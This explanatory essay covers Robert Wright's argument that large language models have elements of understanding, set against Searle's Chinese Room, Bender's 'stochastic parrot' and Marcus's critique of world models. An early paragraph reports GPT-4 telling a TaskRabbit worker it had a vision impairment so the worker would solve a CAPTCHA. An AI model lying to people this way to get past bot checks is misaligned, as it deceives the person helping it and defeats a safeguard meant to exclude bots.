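# Robert Wright's Nonzero debate over whether large language models understand things

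## Robert Wright, Nonzero and the Chinese Room argument

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who publishes the Nonzero newsletter and hosts the Nonzero podcast. Since 2023 he has used both to argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have some elements of understanding. Several of his guests reject this claim, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The dispute is partly about how the models work and partly about an older question, whether running a computer program could ever amount to understanding. The philosopher John Searle famously argued in 1980 that it could not.

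*Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Wright's career through The New Republic, Time and The Atlantic to Bloggingheads.tv, a video-interview site he founded years before podcasts became common. The newsletter is named after his book *Nonzero*, which argues that much of human history has been shaped by situations where one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Wright is a generalist whose other books cover evolutionary psychology, religion and Buddhism. He has also written repeatedly about technology, including Time's cover story when IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

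Wright first encountered the ideas behind LLMs in 1983, when he interviewed a little-known computer scientist named Geoffrey Hinton for The Wilson Quarterly. Most AI researchers then wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. Hinton favored neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain and consist of many simple, connected units. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Wright recalled that his article described a network with a separate node for each sense of a word, so that "throw" would have one node for throwing a ball and another for throwing a dance. He assumed that people would have to put those meanings into the machine. Forty years later he concluded that he had got this "exactly backwards," as he wrote in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026), an excerpt from his book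 *The God Test*.

Wright returned to AI through a book about cognitive empathy that he was working on in late 2022. Cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what another person believes, feels or wants, without necessarily sharing the feeling. On November 30, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wright (2022) offered subscribers a draft chapter opening in *Is there a cognitive empathy “module”?*

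The following March, researchers testing OpenAI's newer model GPT-4 reported that it had recruited a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. In *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy!*, an essay for the NonZero Newsletter, Wright reasoned that to tell this lie, the model had to have something like a representation of the worker's state of mind, or at least behaved as if it had one.

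He then tried a test of his own. He described a teacher humiliating a student in front of the class and asked what was going on in the mind of a classmate who was attracted to that student's girlfriend. ChatGPT's list of possibilities began with "schadenfreude." Wright told Lichtenberg that the answer convinced him the model "really understands human nature." One well-chosen word is weak evidence for that, but the episode shows how he came to machine understanding through psychology, and he has continued to compare what models do with what human minds do.

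### How a language model learns

In 1983, Wright did not foresee how little anyone would need to tell the machine about language. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a word, or piece of a word, is in its context. For today's chatbots, the context is the preceding text.

Training starts with a network whose connections have more or less random strengths. Software feeds it a stretch of text, say "she poured the tea into a," and holds back the next word. The network assigns a probability to every word it could produce. Early in training, these probabilities are nearly useless. An algorithm compares them with the held-back word, "cup," calculates how each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each strength very slightly to make "cup" more probable. The process then repeats with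 other stretches of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable values, and Bender and colleagues put its training data at 570 gigabytes of text.

A large language model writes a reply by predicting one word at a time. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to completing a torn film script that includes a person's question to an AI assistant but is missing the assistant's lines. The model predicts the first missing word, adds it to the script, and predicts the next word from the longer script. Companies first train models to predict words, then train them further to make their replies helpful and improve their reasoning. Most of the argument over understanding concerns what happens inside a network as it gets better at prediction.

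No one gives the network a dictionary. The training text may well include dictionary entries, but they are just more words to predict, and no programmer connects them to the network's internal workings. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system works much better if it starts with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever." Hinton added that the system ends up with a great deal of such knowledge, but that people did not put it in.

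A network can only calculate with numbers, so the model represents each word as a long list of numbers called a *vector*. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In an example from Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, "puppy" and "dog" both appear near "bark," "leash" and "vet," so even a reader who has never seen either animal could tell that the words are related. One of the main disagreements between Wright and his critics is whether such a vector captures a word's meaning or only how the word is used.

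### Searle's room

Wright set out to overturn an argument that Searle (1980) made in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer no, because Schank's group had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood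 the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, asks the reader to imagine him locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that specify which Chinese symbols to send back. He can follow the rules because they identify each symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the symbols he sends back answers. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

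Searle's thought experiment includes a control condition that retellings often leave out. The people outside the room also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His English and Chinese answers are equally good to someone who reads only the answers, but he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese.

In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese. So running the program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it has nothing he lacks. Searle summarizes this by saying that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics." *Syntax* here means the rules for handling symbols, which can operate on shape alone, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. The man in the room can learn that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle," but he can't learn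 from this that one of them refers to hamburgers.

The distinction relies on the philosophical term *intentionality*, which Searle defines as the feature of some mental states by which they are about things in the world. It has little to do with doing something on purpose. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for lunch is about lunch, but a general anxiety with no object has no intentionality. On his account, the symbols in a computer are about something only for the people who write the program or read the output. An adding machine, for example, can print "4" without understanding that the figure means four.

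Searle was in some ways more open to the idea of thinking machines than his reputation suggests. He wrote that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines, and he allowed that an artificial device might understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he denied that a program could confer those powers, any more than a computer simulation of a rainstorm could leave anyone wet. He said his own understanding of German was partial, but the computer's understanding was "zero." Wright therefore contradicts him even by claiming that LLMs have only some elements of understanding.

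Searle had presented the argument to AI researchers before he published it, and he answered their objections in the paper. Three of those objections are relevant to LLMs.

Defenders of the *systems reply* concede that the man does not understand Chinese but hold that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper. Searle responds by having the man memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system is now entirely inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. This response is less decisive than Searle thought, because it assumes that if the man does not understand, no process running inside him does either, and a defender of the systems reply would dispute that. Searle considers a separate Chinese subsystem in the man but dismisses it as implausible, so the argument here depends heavily on whether a reader shares his intuition.

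The *robot reply* proposes putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to the world. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. He would have no way of knowing that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent back were moving the robot's legs. This 46-year-old exchange already raises the question of whether a chatbot that can process photographs is any closer to knowing what an apple is.

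According to the *brain simulator reply*, a program would surely understand Chinese if it reproduced every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by replacing the rulebook with water pipes, one for each connection between neurons, and having the man turn the valves. The right answers come out, but Searle still sees no understanding, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings and none of the brain's power to produce mental states. So replacing hand-written rules with neural networks does not by itself defeat his argument. An LLM on a computer chip is also a program, and a man with enough paper and time could do its arithmetic by hand. If LLMs escape the argument, it must be because of something that training builds inside them.

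Searle also anticipated an appeal to *information processing*, the idea that if a brain and a computer process information in the same way, the computer has what matters about the mind. He thought the phrase was ambiguous. If processing information involves grasping what the information is about, computers do not do it. If it involves no such grasp, thermostats and stomachs process information too. Wright's definition of understanding compares the structures of information processing in models and brains, so this dispute applies directly to it.

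Consciousness plays almost no part in Searle's argument. *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Wright's NonZero Newsletter essay on Searle, goes slightly too far in claiming that the 1980 paper never mentions it. Searle names it once, beside intentionality, among the things that some other chemistry might produce. But Wright is right that no step of the argument depends on whether the computer feels anything, so he can discuss understanding while leaving the question of machine consciousness open.

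### Where "stochastic parrot" comes from

The best-known modern label for the skeptical view comes from the 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Most of the paper is instead about large models' energy use, the prejudices in internet text, and the difficulty of documenting such large collections of it. The paper was in the news before it was published. In December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced that the company had fired her after a dispute over the paper, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021).

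"Stochastic" means governed by probability. Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase when they described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." They argue, first, that language pairs form with meaning, and the training data contains only the form. Second, people who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the other person knows, while a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, the output seems to make sense because human readers are so practiced at finding sense in words that they supply it themselves.

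Searle, too, had placed the meaning in the minds of the people using the machine, and Wright calls those who talk of stochastic parrots Searle's "intellectual heirs." But their arguments only partly overlap. Searle's applies to every possible program, whatever its data, while Bender and her co-authors rest much of theirs on the data available to a particular kind of system. A change in the training data could therefore affect their argument but not his.

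### The debate in order

Wright has returned to the subject in essays, podcast episodes and a book. The dates given for the episodes are those of recording.

- Around the end of March 2023: the NonZero Newsletter essay on ChatGPT and cognitive empathy.
- April 4, 2023: *How Human is AI?*, with Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist who had given language models theory-of-mind tests.
- June 27, 2023: *How Does AI Work?*, with Timothy Nguyen of Google.
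- August 16, 2023: *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI.
- February 13, 2024: *Does AI Understand Things?*, with Gary Marcus.
- February 22, 2024: the NonZero Newsletter essay on Searle, "Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things."
- August 6, 2024: *Understanding AI "Understanding"*, with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.
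- January 20, 2026: *The Case Against AI*, with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, co-authors of the book *The AI Con*.
- June 23, 2026: *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning*, from the publisher Simon & Schuster.

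## Wright's case that language models have elements of understanding

Wright's argument depends on his definition of understanding, which he gives in two versions in his NonZero Newsletter essay on Searle. In the looser version, a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people experience understanding. The stricter version requires structures of information processing that are "functionally comparable" to the ones critical to understanding in the human brain. Functionally comparable structures do the same job, even if they are made of different material and work by different steps.

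On this definition, a system can partly understand. A brain must have some way of representing what words mean, and Wright counts this as one element of understanding. If a computer has one too, it has that element, whatever else it lacks. He made this point in August 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*. The essay claims that LLMs have "key elements" of understanding but not all of them. As an example of a gap, it mentions a model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when asked about her.

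One difficulty is that, as Wright says, nobody knows how the brain represents the meaning of a word. He is therefore comparing language models with a job that the brain must somehow do, and if that job is described too loosely, almost anything could be said to do it. The restaurant program that Searle criticized in 1980 also stored information about the world and used it to answer questions. A useful definition of understanding has to exclude that program, or at least rank it well below an LLM.

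### Why Wright leaves consciousness out

Wright's definition uses human experience only to identify which brain processes to compare with the machine's. The machine has to match that processing, whether or not it feels anything. Wright follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in saying that a being is conscious if it is like something to be that being. He thinks we may never know whether this is true of an AI.

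Wright explained the reason on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). Two scientists can look at the same data about an electron, he said, but they cannot both look at an experience and compare notes. He said he was 99.99 percent confident that his wife is conscious and 98 percent confident that his dog is. He doesn't rule out that some AIs are already conscious. In his June 2026 conversation on *The Cognitive Revolution*, he added that consciousness might be a property of goal-seeking intelligent systems in general, but he still thought it should not be the criterion for understanding.

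Searle's position seems to have shifted. Wright quotes him recalling in 2010 that the Chinese Room had shown a program to be insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality," although the 1980 argument was about intentionality. The change was under way by 1990, when *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) opened by asking whether a machine can have conscious thoughts. Wright also gathers from Searle's other writings that Searle thought an unconscious mental state can be about something only if it could become conscious. If so, Searle's kind of intentionality depends on consciousness, and nobody could establish that a model has it by inspecting how the model works.

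Wright replies that this would make the skeptic's claim immune to counterargument. That is a good reason to look for a definition that people can investigate. But consciousness may still be part of what people ordinarily mean by understanding, and a skeptic who thinks so can reasonably reject Wright's definition.

### A map of word meanings

Searle said programs have syntax but no semantics. Wright answers by pointing to the vectors a model learns for words. He calls the space they occupy *semantic space* and explains it with a graph of animals. The horizontal axis shows how lethal an animal is, and the vertical axis shows how fast it is. He places the rattlesnake at (8,3), the tiger at (10,10) and the scorpion at (5,2). Ordinary geometry then gives the distance between any two animals.

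| Pair | Distance | Angle seen from (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake and scorpion | √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 | about 1° |
| Rattlesnake and tiger | √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3 | about 24° |
| Tiger and scorpion | √(5² + 8²) ≈ 9.4 | about 23° |

The rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion than to the tiger, which seems right for two slow, venomous animals, even though neither axis measures venom. The angles are included because *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025), a survey of philosophical positions on LLMs, points out that language models rely on cosine distance, which depends on the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. By that measure the rattlesnake and the scorpion are almost identical, because each has a lethality score about two and a half times its speed score. Adding a third axis for size, as Wright suggests, would change these comparisons again.

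The example is simpler than a real model. Someone chose the two axes, named them and scored the animals, whereas in an LLM, training sets the numbers and nobody labels the dimensions. An LLM also has far more dimensions. Nathan Labenz, who discussed the essay with Wright on The Cognitive Revolution, said that the list of numbers a model passes from one layer of its network to the next is typically between 4,000 and 16,000 long. That is still much too short to give every concept its own number, so each number contributes to many concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers. Wright writes that a tiger's stripes, fur and four legs could each in principle have a dimension, but in a real model, a trait like stripes is more likely to be a pattern across the list.

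"Apple" can mean a fruit or a company, so a model also uses the surrounding words to determine which vector applies.

Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than either is to "tree." Wright concludes that the vector for a word such as "tiger" does a job comparable to that of whatever holds the word's meaning in a person's brain. He also thinks the comparison with parrots fails here, because a parrot can repeat a sentence but can't paraphrase it. To replace "car" with "automobile," a system needs some intermediate layer that links the two words by meaning.

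The man in Searle's room has no such layer, because his rulebook converts one string of symbols directly into another. Wright says an untrained LLM also starts with strings of symbols that mean nothing to it, but it has no rulebook to supply the right answers. It can improve only by building a map that relates the symbols to one another, and by the end of training it uses that map to produce its replies.

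### From the word "apple" to actual apples

Wright anticipates the objection that the map only places words relative to other words. The map must reflect more than spelling, since "apple" lies closer to "banana" than to "Appalachia" or "bandana." But someone could know every distance on it without connecting the word "apple" to actual apples. If intentionality requires that connection, the map doesn't provide it.

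Wright answers with the example of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. If a person points a phone at an apple and asks what it is, the model will identify it, and can add that an apple is a fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. Wright argues that Searle would call this understanding if a human did it, for reasons unrelated to how it felt. The model meets even a strict demand for intentionality because it connects the word to the object.

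This step matters to his case because he conceded to Labenz that a model trained only on text lacks the link to the world that is part of human understanding. So his full answer to Searle applies only to some LLMs, though most of the leading ones can now process images.

### Could Searle's argument survive?

Wright declares the Chinese Room argument, "as classically formulated," dead. He never mentions Searle's answer to the robot reply, that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols. That answer also applies to a phone's camera. A photograph reaches the model as numbers, and the model does more arithmetic to produce the word "apple." A man who did that arithmetic with pencil and paper would never see any fruit, and he couldn't tell which numbers came from the camera and which came from the typed question.

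Searle noticed, however, that anyone who appeals to a robot concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, because they have added a causal connection with the outside world. Wright can accept this concession. He could agree that no program understands merely by running, and still hold that a program with the right connections to the world has part of what understanding requires.

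Searle's dismissal of the camera also has a problem, because the human brain doesn't take in the apple itself either. It receives electrical pulses through the optic nerve, and no single neuron understands where they came from. If relying on such signals rules out understanding in a machine, Searle needs to explain why it doesn't rule it out in people.

His explanation is biological. In the 1990 article he pointed out that certain kinds of thirst occur when a particular peptide makes particular neurons in the hypothalamus fire. He thought all mental states arise from specific processes like this one, and that copying their pattern on a computer would no more produce a mind than a simulated stomach would digest a pizza. But he admitted that scientists knew little about how brains produce mental states, so he could not say which of the brain's powers a chip lacks.

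In the same article, Searle answered the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who had objected that the Chinese Room was aimed at older, rule-based AI rather than neural networks. He replied that any calculation many units can do at once, a single unit can do one step at a time, so the man in the room could do a neural network's work by himself. As a closer match, he proposed a "Chinese gym," a hall full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of the network's nodes and connections. The gym would produce the right Chinese answers, though nobody in it would know any Chinese. The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members has, just as a brain has mental features that none of its neurons has. Searle allowed that it might, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation.

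Replying to Searle in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), the philosopher Copeland argues that Searle's versions of the Chinese room argument for neural networks are fallacious. One gap is that the gym as a whole might understand Chinese even if no man in it does, just as Searle understood English even though none of his neurons did.

But the gym does weaken Wright's claim that his semantic map sets LLMs apart from the room. Someone could write the map into the rulebook. The man could then look up a long list of numbers for each Chinese character, do billions of sums, and convert the result back into characters. The room would now contain the semantic map, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

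Under Wright's definition, the process the man carries out has an element of understanding because it includes a structure that functions to represent meaning. This is so even though the process runs on pencil and paper and the man himself gains no understanding from it. Many people will find this hard to believe, but it follows if understanding is defined by function. The argument amounts to a modern version of the systems reply.

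The outcome therefore depends on whether understanding is more like digestion, which a simulated stomach doesn't perform, or more like addition, which a simulated calculator does. Searle didn't exempt even arithmetic, because he thought a calculator only produces marks that people interpret as numbers. Wright adopts a functional definition of understanding because evidence can bear on it, but he doesn't prove that understanding is a matter of function. If we accept his definition, he has a strong case that LLMs have at least one important element of understanding. Otherwise, Searle's argument applies to an LLM as much as it did to the restaurant program, and Wright has overturned only the narrower assumption that nothing inside an AI program could play the part of a word's meaning.

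Wright allows for this disagreement in his book. In a passage quoted in Finite Ape's blog review, *The God Test*, he says that AIs may still lack some prerequisites for "true understanding" and that readers are free to add as many prerequisites as they like. He expects it to become harder to find a definition that excludes AIs.

### Relations among words and reference to things

Wright's two steps deal with different kinds of semantics. His map of words concerns what Søgaard calls *inferential semantics*, the relations between pieces of language. Someone who knows that buying a car implies buying a vehicle has grasped one such relation. Wright's apple example concerns *referential semantics*, the relation between words and the things they stand for.

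Søgaard finds it odd to deny that LLMs have inferential semantics. A skeptic would have to say that a model has memorized every inference it makes, but models handle text that wasn't in their training data, and most are too small to store more than a small part of that data. One of his examples is a line from a Shakespeare sonnet with its last word missing: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____." A reader who doesn't remember that the word is "viewest" has to guess, and guessing well takes some grasp of how words relate. He suspects that people who say LLMs have only syntax mostly mean that the models lack reference.

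He also offers a criterion that excludes thermostats. In his view, a system with inferential semantics needs something like a graph covering a sizeable share of everyday concepts, with at least some relations that people can recognize, such as one thing being a kind of another. Water clocks fail this test, and so would a program that dealt only with restaurants. The requirement has no exact cut-off, but it gives Wright's definition some of the precision it lacks.

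The case for reference is harder to make. Searle argued in 1990 that symbols have no meaning of their own, because the man in the room could decide that they stand for chess moves, while someone watching through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. Søgaard's evidence makes this argument less convincing for a large map of words. The maps that models learn for different languages are so similar in shape that researchers have aligned them and extracted bilingual dictionaries without giving the software any translations. Researchers have also found simple mathematical mappings from language models' vectors to those of image models, and to measurements of brain activity. A chess interpretation would have to preserve the distances among thousands of words, and it is hard to see what in chess would fit.

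Søgaard concludes that LLMs have at least *weak* reference, meaning that their words correspond to some representation of the world, such as a set of images. *Strong* reference would connect the words to the world itself. He goes further than Wright did with Labenz, since some of this evidence comes from models trained only on text. Searle could still object that matching one set of numbers to another doesn't connect either set to the world.

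Some philosophers look for the source of reference outside the model. A man is called James because someone gave him the name and other people picked it up, not because he fits a description. A model's words may refer to things in the same way, because they come from text by people who were already using them to refer. If so, the model doesn't need a camera. Søgaard worries that this standard is too low, because it would credit a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow periods. He favors a mixture, in which a word like "red" gets its reference mainly from a model's internal map and a proper name gets it mainly from the people who use it. Wright's essay doesn't consider this route, though it could help him account for words for things that can't be photographed.

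### Did the machines discover meaning?

*The God Test* also makes a claim about where the map came from. Wright now says that most AI researchers in 1983 shared his assumption that people would have to put the meanings of words into the machine. He traces this idea to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal predicted that researchers would be able to describe each feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The network Wright described in his article after the Hinton interview came from a psychologist who had written a paper with Hinton.

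In the book, Wright suggests that the machines could be said to have "discovered" that words have meanings, and that people realized this only later. He hedged the claim in interviews, telling The Cognitive Revolution that it was true "in a sense." He was a little bolder with Rozenshtein and with his own listeners, saying that the machines had also invented a system for representing meaning, but he acknowledged that people had told them to use vectors.

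The reviewer at Finite Ape thinks this gets the history badly wrong. In 1950 the linguist Martin Joos defined the "meaning" of a morpheme, the smallest meaningful unit of a word, as the set of probabilities that it occurs in context with each other morpheme. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps," and in the same year Charles Osgood proposed representing meanings as vectors. Search systems later represented documents as vectors based on their terms. By the early 2000s researchers were training neural networks to learn word vectors through a task much like next-word prediction. The people who built LLMs knew this work and added to it. The reviewer grants that nobody chose the coordinates by hand, but says researchers fully intended context statistics to produce useful representations of meaning.

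Wright and the reviewer have a similar disagreement about vision. Wright is struck that networks trained on images develop filters that respond to edges at particular angles, as some neurons in the visual cortex do, although nobody programmed them to detect edges. The reviewer answers that engineers modeled these networks partly on the visual cortex, and that edges are an efficient way to encode natural images in any case.

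The reviewer's argument about the history is stronger than Wright's. "Discovered" suggests that the machines surprised everyone by finding meaning in text, but linguists had predicted that it could be found there, and engineers had spent decades building systems to find it. Wright's claim that nobody supplied the meanings is easier to defend. The reviewer's objection does little to weaken his case that LLMs have elements of understanding. If researchers set out to build systems that learn what words mean and largely succeeded, then LLMs do represent meaning, whoever deserves the credit. The objection does more to weaken his use of the episode as evidence that AI develops in ways its makers can't foresee.

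The older research also shows how much can depend on the definition of "meaning," a word Joos put in quotation marks. His definition covers a word's relations to other words but not the things it refers to, so a system could satisfy it fully without ever having encountered an apple.

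## The skeptics' case and the evidence on pattern matching

Most of Wright's critics accept that a language model learns which words go together, but deny that this gives it any grasp of what the words are about. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus argues that what's missing is a *world model*, a stable internal record of some set of things, which a system updates as they change. An ant has a simple one that tracks its position as it wanders, so it can head straight home. People build one whenever they read a story and remember who has the wallet and who is shouting at whom. A chess program's world model is a board that it updates after every move.

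Marcus uses chess to make his case because its rules never change and are surely in the training data. LLMs play the opening decently, since the standard sequences recur often in their training text. But the number of possible positions grows from 20 after White's first move to billions by the middle of the game, where copying stops working. There the models play worse and start making illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet it made that move in a game one of his readers sent him. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model designed for reasoning, to make an illegal move after only four moves.

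This gap between stating a rule and following it is the most persuasive part of Marcus's case. He sees something similar with facts. ChatGPT once described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although thousands of web pages, including Wikipedia, show that he is American. Marcus argues that an LLM rebuilds the answer from scattered fragments each time instead of consulting a stable record of Shearer, so small differences in the question can change the answer.

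Marcus also complains that nobody can point to the place in an LLM that holds everything it knows about a given person. This argument is weaker, because nobody can find such a place in a brain either, and he is sure that people have world models. In 2025 he allowed one possible exception, a network that seemed to keep track of the board in the game Othello.

Unlike Searle, Marcus does not object to machine understanding in principle, only to one design. On Wright's podcast in 2024, he said he had never seen a field as intellectually narrow as AI, with nearly everyone using the same kind of network. He predicted that by 2030 people would wish researchers had tried other approaches sooner.

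### Bender's octopus

Emily Bender starts from communication rather than from models of the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how each person will respond to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers.

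The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply convincingly by congratulating her. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give her useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between the words and what the speaker intends to communicate.

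A modern chatbot has been trained on the equivalent of vastly more conversations than the octopus overheard, including many about bears. It can give sensible advice, so the example no longer works as a prediction about what such systems will be able to say. Bender can reply that the octopus still wouldn't know what a bear is. Her argument then no longer depends on the system giving a bad answer, and it resembles Searle's, except that Bender and Koller allowed that training on images as well as text might supply some meaning.

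Her book with Alex Hanna makes a broader argument. In a passage quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic dialogue on the future of AI*, they call AI "a marketing term" that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They write that companies use it to make people think software can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity." The point about marketing is reasonable, but we can learn little from it about what any particular model does. The claim about understanding depends on the word "intrinsically" and needs a separate argument, because otherwise no performance by a machine could count as evidence.

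When Bender and Hanna came on Wright's podcast in January 2026, the three discussed the Chinese Room, whether LLMs are really black boxes, and how "neural" neural networks are. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright that June, recalled that Wright kept naming things AI could do and his guests kept calling it useless. This is an opponent's paraphrase, and it describes an argument about whether AI is useful rather than whether it understands. A pocket calculator is useful without understanding anything.

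### Is the map anything more than patterns?

The clearest exchange on this question took place in the comments on Wright and Marcus (2024), a podcast episode about whether AI understands things. One listener argued that an LLM is a far more powerful version of autocomplete, which finds statistical relationships in its training data and applies them to what the user types. Wright replied that the listener kept talking about statistical patterns "without taking into account the internal structures" that models build to handle those patterns. He thought any serious discussion should first consider the models' map of word meanings.

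The listener answered that the map consists of those same statistical relationships, and that calling it "semantic space" is jargon that adds nothing.

Both can be right about what the map is made of. A street map is only ink on paper, and a surveyor could make one by recording only distances. It still represents a city, because its layout matches the streets and people can use it to plan routes they have never taken. So the fact that an LLM's map comes from statistics doesn't settle whether it represents anything. It matters more whether the model uses the map and whether the map still works in unfamiliar situations.

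To show how an LLM would handle an unfamiliar situation, the listener imagined a society whose writings explain mathematics correctly, except that everyone believes 2 + 2 = 5. He argued that an LLM trained on those writings would recite the principles and answer "5" without ever using them to correct the mistake, so it doesn't understand them. But the example assumes that the people in that society understand mathematics well even though they make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't show that the LLM lacks understanding.

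Another commenter suggested that "pattern matching" is just a name for shallow understanding, on the same scale as deeper understanding. This fits Wright's view that understanding comes in parts, but leaves open how far along the scale any model is.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to argue for three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has a concept, which means it recognizes different descriptions as descriptions of one thing. At the second, it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it grasps a principle that ties many facts together.

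The best-known evidence for concepts comes from a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity, which they call a *feature*, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was named, described indirectly, mentioned in other languages or shown in photographs. They checked whether it was simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks, and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest activity. When they artificially increased the feature's activity, the model steered every conversation to the bridge. It answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

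That last step matters because a pattern could track the bridge without affecting anything the model writes. The experiment showed that the model uses the pattern. This supports Wright against the claim that the map is only a label people attach to statistics, and it partly answers Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to anything inside an LLM. But a feature for a bridge is a concept, not the reliable record of facts about the bridge that Marcus says is missing.

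The method for finding features also has problems. Researchers use a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break a model's activity into simpler pieces. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that this network can split one real feature into several or pick up statistical accidents, and that people can misread what a piece stands for. The bridge feature is more convincing than most because of the tests that followed its discovery.

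They cite *grokking* as evidence for the highest level. A network may spend a long time memorizing its training examples while doing badly on new ones, then suddenly become good at those too. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, as though it had replaced a long list of answers with a short rule. We wouldn't expect this from a system that only counted word sequences. But much of this work uses small networks and tidy problems, so it shows that training on examples can produce a general rule, not that a chatbot has one for any particular subject.

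Keyon Vafa and colleagues produced some of the best evidence for the skeptics in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York City. The networks learned to give valid directions almost every time, so they appeared to know the city. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist and flyovers in impossible places. Closing one percent of the streets cut a network's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

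Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* concludes that even the best-performing language models form no true model of the world. The taxi networks can't establish that much by themselves, since they learned only from trips. They do show that a network can give near-perfect answers from a badly wrong map, and that a small change in circumstances can expose the errors. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers understanding from good conversation alone, as Wright sometimes does.

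The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Beckmann and Queloz think models run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, some deeper than others, and they conclude that LLMs achieve understanding in "a fundamentally alien way." This might explain ChatGPT's handling of the queen, since one mechanism could produce the correct explanation of the rule while another, closer to memory, generates the move.

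### Schadenfreude and the popcorn bag

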